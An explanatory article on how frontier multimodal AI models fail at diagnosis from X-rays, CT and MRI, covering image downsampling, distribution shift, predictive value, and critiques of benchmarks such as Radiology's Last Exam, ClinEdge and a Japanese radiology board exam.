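# Where frontier AI models still fail at diagnosis from medical images, and how such failures are found

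## Medical images, multimodal models and what "out-of-distribution" means

Medical images are the pictures clinicians use to find disease and follow its course. They include X-rays, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans, ultrasound, photographs of the skin and retina, and slides of tissue under a microscope. Software has helped interpret these images for decades, but mostly with a separate program for each kind of finding. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given date. Many are multimodal, which here means that they accept images as well as text, so a patient or doctor can upload an X-ray and ask what is wrong.

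The models' answers are often right, but some are wrong on images that a specialist would interpret correctly, and the wording of a wrong answer may not reveal the error. Locating these errors requires terms from machine learning for how a new image can differ from a model's training images, and terms from epidemiology for how often a diagnostic test is right and in which patients.

### How a multimodal model takes in an image

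A language model processes text as tokens, the short pieces into which software splits it. A multimodal model turns images into tokens as well. *LLM Agents Can See Code Repositories* (2026), a paper on a different use of these models, describes the usual design. The software cuts the image into patches of fixed size. A vision encoder (a neural network trained on images) converts each patch into a list of numbers, and a projection layer converts that list into the form that the language model uses for words. The image tokens then enter the language model together with the tokens of the question and codes that roughly record where each patch was in the image. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, as it does with any other text.

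Image tokens take a lot of computation to process, so developers cap their number, which limits how much detail reaches the model. *A Survey of Token Compression for Efficient Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that non-text tokens make up over 80% of the input in most reasoning tasks. OpenAI counts patches of 32 by 32 pixels. At the "high" detail setting, its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, takes at most 2,500 patches, so a square image of 2,048 pixels a side shrinks to 1,600 pixels a side and loses about 39% of its pixels. At the default setting, the same image keeps its full size. Anthropic's *Vision* gives a patch size of 28 by 28 pixels and a limit of 4,784 tokens for recent Claude models. A chest X-ray of 2,500 by 3,000 pixels would need 9,720 tokens, so the software would reduce it to 1,750 by 2,100, about half the original pixels. Google's *Media resolution* puts the default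 for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 at roughly 1,120 tokens per image, with 2,240 available on request. A large collection of fluid around the lung will still be visible after this kind of shrinking, but a hairline fracture may not be. Two studies of the same model can also give it different versions of the same image if they use different settings.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models accept only ordinary picture files such as PNG and JPEG, and do not receive the metadata. Hospital scans carry a header that records, among other things, the distance between pixels in millimetres. Without that distance, or a ruler printed on the image, a model has no sound basis for stating the size of a lump. OpenAI calls its models unsuitable for specialised medical images like CT scans, and Anthropic states that Claude is not designed to interpret complex scans such as CT or MRI. Both statements concern intended use,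 and neither includes an error rate.

A specialised classifier is simpler than a multimodal model. It is trained on labelled medical images for one task or a fixed list of findings, and returns a number for each finding. A hospital can choose the number above which a result counts as positive. *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 200 publications, describes such networks as optimised for one clinical objective at a time, with no automatic transfer to another. A multimodal model can name any disease it can put into words, and can take the patient's history into account. But it has no built-in threshold, and its statement of certainty is generated text. Because the question and image enter as one sequence, its answer can also depend more on the question than on the image.

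### From a scan to a few pictures

An X-ray is a single image, but a CT or MRI exam is a stack of cross-sections, often several hundred, that a radiologist scrolls through. Most multimodal models take flat images, so someone has to decide which slices to send and how to render them.

The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Google Research and Google DeepMind, 2026) describes one such conversion in detail. MedGemma 1.5 is a small open model for medical use. Its developers resize each slice to 896 by 896 pixels and send the model at most 85 slices, or 21,760 tokens. From a longer stack they take 85 evenly spaced slices, so a 340-slice scan would lose three quarters of its slices. They also convert brightness. CT measures how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays in Hounsfield units, where water is 0 and air is about −1,000, but the vision encoder handles only 256 levels per colour channel. The developers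 therefore use the red, green and blue channels for three different ranges, which radiologists call windows. The red channel spans 2,048 units, about 8 per level. The blue channel spans only 0 to 80, about 0.3 per level, because fresh bleeding and the boundary between grey and white matter in the brain show up as very small differences. A user who uploads a screenshot sends only one window, and everything outside it is already uniformly black or white.

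*Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) converted scans differently, taking a slice every 5 mm from the middle 80% of each scan, up to 48 slices. Each CT slice was rendered in one window for the lungs and another for the soft tissue in the centre of the chest. The researchers sent each slice to the model as a separate request and, for yes-or-no findings on CT, kept the highest probability from any slice. The model therefore never used two neighbouring slices to produce an answer, which matters even for ordinary questions. For example, a small round spot in the lung may be a nodule or a blood vessel cut across, and a radiologist tells them apart by following the spot through neighbouring slices.

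Sending more slices does not always make up for the loss. *Beyond Medical Diagnostics* (2026) compared three slices at right angles to each other with 20 parallel slices tiled into a single picture, using questions about spatial reasoning. All three models compared, including GPT-5.4, scored better on average with three slices, though GPT-5.4 did better with 20 on questions about direction. Tiling covers more of the scan but lowers the resolution, since each slice gets only a small part of the picture.

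According to Ye and colleagues, whether a few selected views are enough depends on the task. They can suffice when they show the decisive evidence, but judging a lesion's extent, its relation to nearby structures or its growth since the last examination may require the whole volume. One could add that whoever selects the slice with the lesion on it has already done part of the diagnosis. A test that supplies this slice measures whether a model can recognise the disease, but not whether it could have found the lesion itself.

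### Distribution shift

Let x stand for an image and y for the correct diagnosis. The joint distribution p(x, y) describes how often each combination of picture and diagnosis occurs. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, speak of dataset shift when outside factors make this distribution differ between training and testing, and they extend the idea to differences between development data and the patients met in use. This is distribution shift, and Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, name it as a frequent reason why medical imaging models fail at new hospitals. The joint distribution factorises in two ways,

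p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y),

and it helps to ask which factor has changed.

Sometimes only the distribution of the images, p(x), changes. Castro and colleagues imagine a model that outlines brain tumours, built on scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI machine and then used on scans from conventional 1.5-tesla machines. The image quality differs, but the tumours are the same.

The frequency of disease, p(y), can change while each disease looks the same as before. For example, a model developed at a referral clinic where half the patients have the disease may be used in a screening programme where very few do. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability of disease for the same image is then lower. If the new frequency is known, the model's probabilities can be corrected by multiplying the probability of each diagnosis by p_new(y)/p_train(y), then rescaling them to sum to one.

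A change in what the labels mean is harder to deal with. The image stays the same but its correct label changes, so p(y|x) differs for reasons unrelated to frequency. For example, two eye clinics might grade the same retinal photograph on different scales. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy except recalibrating the labels or annotating part of the data again, and Abdelsamea and colleagues consider this the most severe form of shift.

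Finally, a disease may be missing from the training data. A chest X-ray classifier trained in 2019 had no examples of COVID-19. Its p_train(y) for that disease is zero, so the correction above would divide by zero, and the classifier can at best output "pneumonia". *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) treats a new pandemic disease as a change in p(x), which seems right only as long as the old labels still fit. Whether a disease is missing is less clear for a multimodal model, which may have learned a great deal about it from text but trained on few or no images of it.

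Real cases mix these changes. In Castro and colleagues' tumour example, the patients in the training data are also older than those in the clinic, which changes both how the brains look and how often each tumour type occurs. A disease can also look different from one population to another, which is a change in p(x|y).

"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) describes individual inputs or whole datasets affected by such a shift, but usage varies. *Medical-Checklist* (Limanond, Suganuma and Okatani, 2026) uses the term for inputs that differ from those in training. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* applies it to data that was not used at any stage of development. This is easier to check, but an unused dataset from a new hospital may still closely resemble the datasets that were used. For diagnosis, the differences that matter are those that may make what the model learned unreliable. Developers of frontier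 models do not publish their full training data, so outsiders can usually only infer that an image is out-of-distribution for such a model. Limanond and colleagues raise this difficulty for OpenAI's older GPT-4V.

### How often a positive answer is right

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, give the standard definitions. Sensitivity is the probability that a person with the disease tests positive, and specificity is the probability that a person without it tests negative. The positive predictive value is the probability that a person who tests positive has the disease, and the negative predictive value is the probability that a person who tests negative does not have it. Patients and doctors usually want the predictive values, which depend heavily on how common the disease is.

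Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1,000 people take the test.

| Share who are ill | Ill, positive | Ill, negative | Well, positive | Well, negative | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 450/500 = 90% |
| 1% | 9 | 1 | 99 | 891 | 9/108 ≈ 8% |

Overall accuracy is 90% in both rows. But a positive result is nearly always right in the first group and nearly always wrong in the second, where false alarms among the 990 healthy people far outnumber the nine true findings.

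A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. Like predictive value, calibration depends on the population. A model that attached 90% confidence to every positive result would be perfectly calibrated on the positives in the first row and far too confident on those in the second. The reweighting described above corrects this. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The odds of disease have fallen from 1:1 to 1:99, so the corrected odds are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, which is a confidence of about 8%. However, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), which studied chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, warns that correcting for disease frequency may drastically worsen calibration if the real cause of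 the problem is a change in the images.

The table also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay at 90% in both groups, which they rarely do. A group in which half the people are ill often consists of hospital patients with advanced disease and controls who are plainly healthy, while the ill people in a screening programme tend to have early disease, close to the borderline between ill and healthy. Usher-Smith and colleagues explain that errors concentrate near this borderline, so measured accuracy depends on how many borderline people the sample contains. In their hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection reaches 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity when the study compares infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, the figures fall to 72% and 92%. For a doctor whose patients have a 10% chance of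 infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time with the first pair of figures and 50% of the time with the second.

This distortion, called spectrum bias, occurs when the test cases are harder, easier or more often diseased than those seen in practice. The effect can be large in imaging. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a meta-analysis of MRI for ruptured silicone breast implants, in which accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients with symptoms than in studies of patients without (presumably measured in odds, since a percentage could not rise that far). A test set of rare and difficult cases will make an AI model look worse than it would in an ordinary clinic, and a set of textbook images will make it look better.

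### Choosing an answer and producing one

The form of the question also matters. Multiple-choice tests, in which the model picks from a list of diagnoses, are easy to score, but with four options a blind guess is right 25% of the time. The model can also use the list to decide what to look for, and a patient's X-ray doesn't come with such a list. Limanond and colleagues point out that many medical question sets have unevenly distributed answers, which a model can exploit without understanding the image. Their test pairs each image with two captions, one of them with a single medical term swapped at random (such as "arteriography" for "plain x-ray"), and splits the correct answers evenly between the two positions, so that guessing yields 50%. Four medical multimodal models, all older than today's frontier models, could not reliably reject the false caption, although it was usually nonsensical.

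In a free-response test, the model must produce the diagnosis or write the whole report. This is closer to practice but harder to mark, because the same finding can be worded in many ways and an answer can be partly right. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* tests both classification and report writing on chest X-rays from a public collection, MIMIC-CXR. On one set of these X-rays, the general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash almost matched MedGemma at classifying five conditions, with an F1 score (which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value) of 88.4 against 89.5. In report writing, scored by overlap with the findings in the radiologist's own text, Gemini 3 Flash scored 7.4 against MedGemma's 27.2. The two tests use different scales, and part of the gap in report writing probably reflects MedGemma's familiarity with the house style of the reports. A low free-response score can therefore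 mean that a model missed the disease, or that it described the disease in words that earned no credit.

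## Hard cases set against specialists

Researchers can find where models fail by asking specialists for images they consider difficult, giving those images to the models, and having specialists mark the answers. Two recent studies did this with frontier models, one in radiology and one mostly in orthopaedics, and the models did badly in both. Yet Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model released in November 2025, scored higher than five newly certified radiologists on a specialist board examination, which is also full of difficult images. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the cases were chosen, what information the models received besides the image, and how the answers were marked.

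### Radiology's Last Exam

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari et al., 2025) uses 50 "spot diagnosis" cases (24 CT, 13 MRI and 13 X-ray), in which an experienced radiologist can name the disease from the image alone. Two board-certified radiologists chose them from cases sent in by radiologists and trainees at several institutions. Each case had to have a single unambiguous diagnosis that needed no laboratory result or further test, and both selectors had to have seen such a case in the previous five years. A reverse image search found no copies in public datasets.

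Four radiologists, four trainees and five models gave one diagnosis for each case, without patient history. The researchers used the models' ordinary web interfaces in August 2025, with reasoning modes switched on, and ran every case three times. Experts marked the answers blind, giving one point for an exact match, half a point for a partly correct answer and nothing for a wrong one.

The radiologists averaged 83% and the trainees 45%. GPT-5 scored highest among the models with 30% (95% confidence interval 20 to 42%), followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 29%, OpenAI's o3 with 23%, Grok-4 with 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 with 1%. The human averages need some caution because, unlike the models' averages, they don't match the breakdown by image type. In that breakdown, the trainees scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which averages to 56%, and the radiologists' scores average to 87%. The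 trainees beat every model whichever average is correct, but their lead over GPT-5 could be 15 or 26 points.

Longer reasoning barely improved GPT-5's score. Through OpenAI's API, the model scored 25% at low effort and 26% at high effort, while the average time per answer rose from 10 to 66 seconds. It may have already missed the decisive detail in the image, in which case further reasoning could not recover it.

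The answers also varied from run to run. Agreement between GPT-5's marks across three runs averaged a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The same image could therefore earn a point in one run and none in the next. Claude Opus 4.1 had a kappa near zero, but it gave so few correct answers that the statistic means little.

Two published cases show how much the models differed. On a CT image of a Spigelian hernia, in which tissue pushes through a weak spot at the side of the abdominal wall, the five models gave five different wrong answers: omental infarction, intussusception, midgut volvulus, small bowel obstruction and abdominal aortic aneurysm. On an MRI of Dandy-Walker malformation, a developmental defect of the cerebellum, four models, including Claude Opus 4.1, named the condition, but GPT-5, which had the highest average score, diagnosed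 an arachnoid cyst.

The prompt forbade any statement of uncertainty, so this test can't show whether a model would have hedged if allowed. Datta and colleagues keep the cases private to stop developers training on them, and have since built a second version, RadLE 2.0.

### Types of visual error

Datta and colleagues also read the reasoning that the models display before the diagnosis and sorted its errors into perceptual errors (what is in the image and where), interpretive errors (what it means), and communication errors (which arise between the description and the conclusion). They added four biases known from studies of human readers. All the examples below come from GPT-5.

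| Error | Correct diagnosis | What GPT-5 did |
|---|---|---|
| Under-detection | Ureterocele, a balloon-like swelling where the ureter enters the bladder | Missed the swelling |
| Over-detection | The same ureterocele | Described many cysts in two normal kidneys and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease |
| Mislocalisation | Hydatid (parasitic) cyst in the right atrium of the heart | Described a cyst in the middle of the chest but did not place it in the heart |
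| Misinterpretation | Dislocation of the joint between collarbone and shoulder blade | Described the raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder |
| Premature closure | Joubert's syndrome, an inherited brain malformation | Diagnosed central pontine myelinolysis from one abnormal region and stopped |
| Findings and summary disagree | An abnormal chest X-ray | Described a slender heart and over-inflated lungs, then called the X-ray normal |
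| Anchoring | Proximal femoral deficiency, a thigh bone that did not form fully | Started from displaced hips, mentioned signs of the deficiency, then returned to hip dysplasia |
| Availability bias | Several rare chest conditions, such as scimitar syndrome | Mostly gave common acute diagnoses such as pneumonia |
| Inattentional bias | Portal hypertension with enlarged veins in the oesophagus | Discussed an artefact in the spleen and left out the shrunken liver and the veins |
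| Framing effect | Tarsal coalition, here two abnormal fusions between bones of the foot | Identified both fusions but reported only one |

The table is a useful list of things to look for, but it doesn't establish causes. A model's displayed reasoning is generated text and may not record how the model reached its answer, and Datta and colleagues describe the patterns as tendencies they observed, not as established mechanisms. They attribute the common chest diagnoses to the make-up of public training datasets, which is plausible but untested. The tarsal coalition error may be due more to the prompt, which required a single diagnosis. The researchers also call perceptual errors prevalent but don't publish a count for each type, so readers can't use the taxonomy to rank errors by frequency.

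### ClinEdge: 32 patients and seven systems

Radiology's Last Exam requires only the name of a disease. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) often also asked what should be done for the patient. Their 32 cases come from real patients, most of them with bone or joint problems. Twenty-five cases have X-rays, three have MRI scans, two have X-rays and CT, one has a photograph and one has no image. Every case includes a vignette, a short written patient history.

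Each case had to have a feature that clinicians expected would defeat pattern matching, such as a second injury that is easy to miss, an implant whose type determines the next operation, or a complaint that is best left alone. The reference answer was what had happened to the patient, based on the imaging report, the findings at surgery and the treatment that resolved the problem.

The team gave each case once to each of seven systems through their public interfaces, at the highest reasoning setting available: ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Fable 5, Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek Vision, Perplexity Sonar 2.0 and Sarvam 105B. Eleven cases were multiple-choice, with three to five options. To pass these, a system had to choose the right option and support it with a sound reading of the image. The other 21 cases asked for a free response, which passed if acting on it would have resulted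 in acceptable care. Anurag Sharma, an orthopaedic surgeon, marked every response, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the marks.

Of the 224 evaluations, 47 (21%) passed. Copilot and Sarvam 105B did best, passing 8 of 32 cases each, and ChatGPT and DeepSeek did worst, with 5 each. With so few cases, this gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.55). All seven systems passed the same one case and failed the same eleven. Four Perplexity runs broke down for technical reasons, leaving 220 answers to grade. Sharma and colleagues kept those runs in the denominator, but removing them barely changes the overall rate.

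### The five families of failure

Sharma and colleagues divide the errors into 18 types and five families. In the first family, image analysis, the typical error is to report one abnormality and overlook another. Human readers also make this mistake, which radiologists call satisfaction of search. In one case, released in full, a 25-year-old man was in a road accident two days earlier, and the systems are asked only for the diagnosis. His X-ray shows fractures of the femur and the patella (kneecap). ChatGPT and Gemini answered correctly, one system found the femur fracture but missed the patella fracture, three got the diagnosis wrong, and the X-ray failed to upload to Perplexity. On an unreleased hip X-ray, all seven systems missed a hidden second fracture. In another case, systems described a fracture and a fixation that had never existed and missed the hardware that was in the patient.

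The next family covers reasoning about diagnosis and treatment. In one case, also public, a 73-year-old woman who had a knee replacement three years ago has pain and swelling after a fall. All seven systems failed it. Most diagnosed a fracture around the implant, but from the same X-ray some placed it in the femur and others in the tibia. Two recommended replacing the implant, which the grader considered unnecessary. Readers cannot fully check the grading because Sharma and colleagues published the history, the image and the scores, but not the correct diagnosis. Their phrase "supposed injury" suggests that there was no fracture.

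In the cases about the patient's history, systems rely too much on the text or fail to use it properly. One case pairs an image with a history written to conflict with it. All seven systems chose the right option, but three still failed the case because they had misread the image or had not analysed it independently. Another case has no image, and its vignette describes alarming symptoms along with their harmless explanation, but six of the seven systems ordered tests for a serious disease.

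The remaining families are inconsistency and sensitivity to the form of the question. As an example of inconsistency, ChatGPT had given a different diagnosis for the knee-replacement case on an earlier date. To test sensitivity to form, the team wrote six cases in both multiple-choice and free-response versions, with the same patient and images. Testing seven systems gave 42 pairs of verdicts, and in 16 of them (38%) the system passed one version and failed the other.

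### Other explanations for the ClinEdge results

Systems that sometimes change their answers would produce flips even if they saw the same version twice, so the 38% flip rate should be compared with the rate expected without any effect of question format, not with zero. Sharma and colleagues call the effect real because the confidence interval, from 25 to 53%, excludes zero. In the six paired cases, 20 of 84 verdicts were passes, about 24%. If each verdict were an independent draw with that probability, the two verdicts in a pair would differ 2 × 0.24 × 0.76 ≈ 36% of the time, close to the observed 38%.

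Repeated answers from one system are usually more consistent than independent draws. If these systems were about as repeatable as GPT-5 was in Radiology's Last Exam, with a kappa of 0.64, run-to-run variation alone would produce different results in roughly 13% of pairs, or five or six of the 42. A failed upload may explain one more flip, since Perplexity never received the X-ray in the free-response version of the two-fracture case. The clearest sign of a format effect is a neck case that one system passed as multiple choice and all seven passed as free response, because six flips in the same direction are unlikely to be noise. The other ten flips split six to four between the two directions. Each system would have to answer each version several times to settle whether format has an effect, and Sharma and colleagues plan repeated runs.

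They also argue that the systems fail together. Two systems both passed or both failed 74.4% of cases on average, against 66.8% "if failures were independent". The second figure is calculated from the overall pass rate of 21%, as 0.21² + 0.79² ≈ 0.668, which assumes that every case is equally hard. If some cases are harder than others, even systems that fail independently will agree more often than this. For example, suppose that half of the cases are impossible for every system, and that each system independently passes each of the others with a probability of 42%, so that the average is still 21%. Agreement is then 100% on the impossible cases and 0.42² + 0.58² ≈ 51% on the others, or about 76% overall, slightly more than ClinEdge found. Differences in difficulty could therefore explain the agreement without the shared defect from similar training data that Sharma and colleagues suggest.

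The practical advice that a second AI model adds little as a second opinion still holds despite this objection. At the observed rate of agreement, a second system gets right about 16% of the cases that the first gets wrong, compared with 21% if their errors were fully independent. Both figures are low, and a patient with two conflicting answers still has to decide which one to believe.

On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong option, which is another argument for shared failure, but the format makes such agreement more likely. A released case about a broken pelvis has three options, two of them wrong, so if all seven systems answer incorrectly, at least four must give the same wrong answer. The team also took several of the wrong options from systems' earlier free responses, which makes models especially likely to choose them. In Radiology's Last Exam, which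 offered no options, the five models gave five different diagnoses for the same hernia.

The team's choice of cases also affects the finding that models tend to overtreat. One of its criteria for including a case was that intervention would be tempting but wrong, and in such cases a model can err only by doing too much. To show a general tendency to overtreat, the test would need a similar number of cases in which doing too little is the tempting mistake.

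It is unclear whether all seven systems could read the images at all. One of the two joint leaders was Sarvam AI's 105B model, whose model card, *Sarvam-105B*, labels it a text-generation model and lists no image benchmarks. The company's documentation describes it as a chat language model that powers an assistant called Indus, and lists no image input. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam Vision* introduces a separate, much smaller model for images, aimed largely at documents, charts and captions. When Sarvam AI released the 105B model, it still described models for multimodal conversation as a next step.

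Indus may pass uploaded pictures to another model, in which case ClinEdge tested a combination that it does not describe. If Indus does not, a system that could not see the X-rays tied for first place, and a score of 8 in 32 is little evidence of how well a model reads images. ClinEdge has no text-only baseline (a model's score without the images), which would have helped show which was the case.

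The grading has weaknesses too. The surgeon who marked the responses had also selected the cases, written the options and designed the marking scheme, and the paper mentions no blinding. Sixteen of the 19 panel members are orthopaedic surgeons and none is a radiologist. Six of the seven answers to the free-response version of the pelvis case received identical marks for accuracy, reasoning, thoroughness and relevance, so the grader may not have distinguished finely between them. The patient's actual course is a strong reference for diagnosis but a weaker one for treatment, since one operation's success does not prove that a different operation would have failed.

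No doctors took the test. Sharma and colleagues say that a surgical trainee should be able to handle this material, but they have no trainee's score to support that, and plan to add physicians in the next version. Keeping 28 cases private protects the test from contamination, but it leaves outsiders only four to examine. Sharma and colleagues also disclose that they may sell evaluations on the private cases, so the people who vouch for those cases could earn money from them. Despite these limitations, individual errors such as the missed kneecap still stand, and they are better supported than the general conclusions about why models make them.

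### High scores on board examinations

Results from radiology board examinations look very different. Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026), in *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, gave four models 327 image-based questions from the exam that Japanese radiologists take after at least five years of training. Only members of the national radiology society can access the questions, so models are less likely to have trained on them. The society does not release the answers, so at least three board-certified radiologists had to agree on each one.

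Gemini 3 Pro answered 85% of questions correctly, Claude Opus 4.5 77%, GPT-5.1 75% and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro 71%. On the 2025 exam alone, Gemini 3 Pro scored 88%. Five radiologists who had just passed that exam scored between 65% and 83%, although they reconstructed their answers three months later. Miki and colleagues also cite work in which Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 passed the European Diploma in Radiology and six models outscored graduating residents on American in-training exams.

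Much of this success did not depend on the images. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro still scored 74%. The images added 11 points for this model and only 3 for GPT-5.1, a difference that could be chance. On the 2025 paper, the three newer models scored between 77% and 81% from the text alone, while the radiologists, who had seen the images, averaged 72%. Gemini 3 Pro did use the images, though. It answered 83 of 94 questions correctly with the right images, 72 with no images, and 65 when the researchers attached images from a different question.

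Models could also misread an image and still choose the right answer. One question concerned a pregnant woman with an ovarian cyst containing a nodule that could be mistaken for cancer. All four models correctly chose an endometriotic cyst, which two of the five radiologists did not. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 never mentioned the nodule, and GPT-5.1 put the cyst on the wrong side of the body. Two radiologists rated the models' descriptions of the images in the 2025 paper. They gave low ratings to 13 of Gemini 3 Pro's 94 answers and to 34 of GPT-5.1's. Across all low-rated answers, the most common fault, at 43%, was describing a lesion that was not there.

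Models and radiologists sometimes got the same questions wrong. One question showed two lung scans, one of blood flow and one of air flow, with similar defects in both. All four models called the air-flow scan normal and reached the wrong diagnosis, and four of the five radiologists also got the question wrong. The radiologists' results show that this question was hard for specialists too, but ClinEdge has no such comparison for the eleven cases that every system got wrong.

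The study also ran the questions with images five times, and the newer models changed their answer at least once on 15% to 24% of them. This is another reason to expect that some of ClinEdge's flips would happen even without a change of format.

Two models took both the Japanese exam and Radiology's Last Exam. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71% on the first and 29% on the second. OpenAI's o3 scored 23% on Radiology's Last Exam. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* (2025), an earlier study of the Japanese exam with 233 questions, reports that o3 scored 72% with images and 67% without them. The models' medical knowledge can hardly have changed between the two tests. The Japanese questions included text and a list of options, whereas Radiology's Last Exam gave the model only an image and asked for a diagnosis. The cases also differ in difficulty, so one cannot attribute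 the whole gap to the format, but o3's score without images shows how much the text and options contributed.

The exam also differs from ClinEdge in its image types. Morton reports in *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam* that the earlier study's 477 images included 184 CT, 159 MRI and 90 nuclear medicine images, but only 15 X-rays. A high score on such an exam is therefore weak evidence that a model can find a second fracture on an X-ray, as many ClinEdge cases require.

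### Early possibilities and final diagnoses

Board questions usually include the information needed to answer them, but a doctor in practice starts with less and has to keep several possibilities open. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested this process in 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, using 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case proceeds in stages, and the model can see the whole conversation so far. It first selects a differential diagnosis (the diseases that could explain the findings so far), then diagnostic tests, a final diagnosis and treatment. At each stage it must select every option that applies.

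The models did best on final diagnoses and worst on differentials, where the failure rate often exceeded 80%. An answer counted as a failure if it left out one correct option or included one wrong one, so TechTarget's report that models could not provide appropriate differential diagnoses more than 80% of the time is too harsh. If a question lists ten diseases and a model judges each correctly 85% of the time, independently, it gets the whole list right only 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20% of the time. It then fails 80% of such questions even though it is right about most of the diseases. The study's other figures suggest a milder weakness. Overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%, and the gap between differential and final diagnosis was about 21 percentage points in a regression.

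Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on one answer too early. This would fit the premature closure seen in Radiology's Last Exam, but the failure rates alone do not establish that models settle early, since a model also fails if it lists too many diseases. They turned reasoning modes off where they could, although the models designed for reasoning scored better as a group. They tested no clinicians, and the cases are public, so the models may have trained on them.

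The study provides even less evidence about images. Of 18 multimodal models, seven scored significantly higher on questions with images, such as chest X-rays and heart tracings, than on questions without them, and the others showed no significant difference. Because the two sets contained different questions, the comparison can't show whether the images helped. The models may have been able to answer from the text alone, as they often could in the Japanese exam.

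*Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* (2026), which did not focus on images, tested models on an exam in prenatal diagnosis. The best models matched or surpassed a mid-career physician overall, but on questions built around a patient's history, even the best of them trailed a chief physician by up to 25 percentage points. A model can evidently recall medical knowledge well and still judge a particular patient's case less well than a specialist, although this exam cannot show whether the same holds for reading a scan.

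### What the choice of cases decides in advance

One well-documented failure proves that a model can miss a broken kneecap, but estimating how often this happens requires a sample in which hard cases are as common as they are in practice. If a model fails 79% of cases as hard as ClinEdge's and 5% of all others, its overall failure rate would be about 5.7% in a clinic where 1% of cases are that hard (0.01 × 79% + 0.99 × 5%) and 19.8% in a clinic where 20% are. Neither ClinEdge nor Radiology's Last Exam measures how common its cases are, and both warn against applying their results to routine practice.

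Expert selection can also widen the gap between humans and models. Radiology's Last Exam admitted only cases with a clear diagnosis of a kind that both selecting radiologists had recently encountered. This leaves out images that puzzle radiologists, including any that a model might have read correctly. The ovarian cyst question shows that such images exist. The four radiologists who took the test had not chosen the cases, so their 83% is a fair score, but their training was similar to the selectors' and they probably had similar blind spots. Models might look much better on a set of images selected because specialists had misread them.

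The errors that specialists describe are perhaps more useful than the percentages, because other researchers can check for the same errors in ordinary patients' images. Sharma and colleagues propose measuring secondary-finding recall, the share of all expert-identified findings in an image that a model reports. Using this measure on consecutive emergency department X-rays, with radiologists reading the same films, would show how often a model overlooks a second fracture and whether it does so more often than the radiologists.

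## X-rays, CT, MRI and ultrasound: which findings and diseases are hardest

Specialists picked the 82 cases in Radiology's Last Exam and ClinEdge for their difficulty. Other researchers have taken hundreds or thousands of images from hospital archives and public collections and asked models one narrow question about each, such as whether a bone is broken. These tests reveal little about how well a model can make a full diagnosis, but they measure sensitivity and specificity with small margins of error, and some compare the models with a doctor or a specialised classifier on the same images. Several models did badly even on common findings that the question named.

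### Bone lesions on X-rays

The X-ray test with the newest models is *Performance of multimodal large language models for the detection and characterization of bone lesions* (2026). It took 3,746 X-rays from a public collection, used 100 to refine the prompt, and tested five models on the other 3,646. About half of those show a tumour (1,589 benign and 228 malignant). The labels come from tissue examination or a consensus of radiologists. Each model received one X-ray at a time, with the patient's age and sex, and had to state whether a lesion was present and, if so, whether it was benign or malignant, without any explanation.

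| Model | Sensitivity for any lesion | Specificity | Malignant tumours called malignant | d′ for any lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 69% | 92% | 29% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 20% | 71% | 1.1 |
| MedGemma 4B | 82% | 53% | 11% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 85% | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 62% | 53% | 2% | 0.4 |

The last column gives d′, calculated from the published sensitivity and specificity. It measures how well a model distinguishes ill patients from healthy ones, separately from how readily it flags disease. The formula is d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that flags ill and healthy patients equally often gets 0, however many it flags. One with 84% sensitivity and 84% specificity gets about 2. The formula relies on idealised assumptions about how decisions are made, so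 small differences in d′ mean little.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows why sensitivity alone is misleading. It reported a lesion on 99% of the X-rays with a tumour, but also on 96% of those without. Its sensitivity for cancer was also high because it called too many X-rays malignant. The published scores imply that it did so for about 1,800 of the 3,646 X-rays, and only 194 of them were.

ChatGPT 5.2 made the opposite error. It called only about 96 X-rays malignant and was right on 66, so it failed to recognise 162 malignant tumours as malignant. The published rates imply that it labelled at least about 130 of these as benign lesions, so in most cases it reported a lesion but got its nature wrong. That could be worse for a patient than an obvious failure, since a reassuring answer may delay a biopsy.

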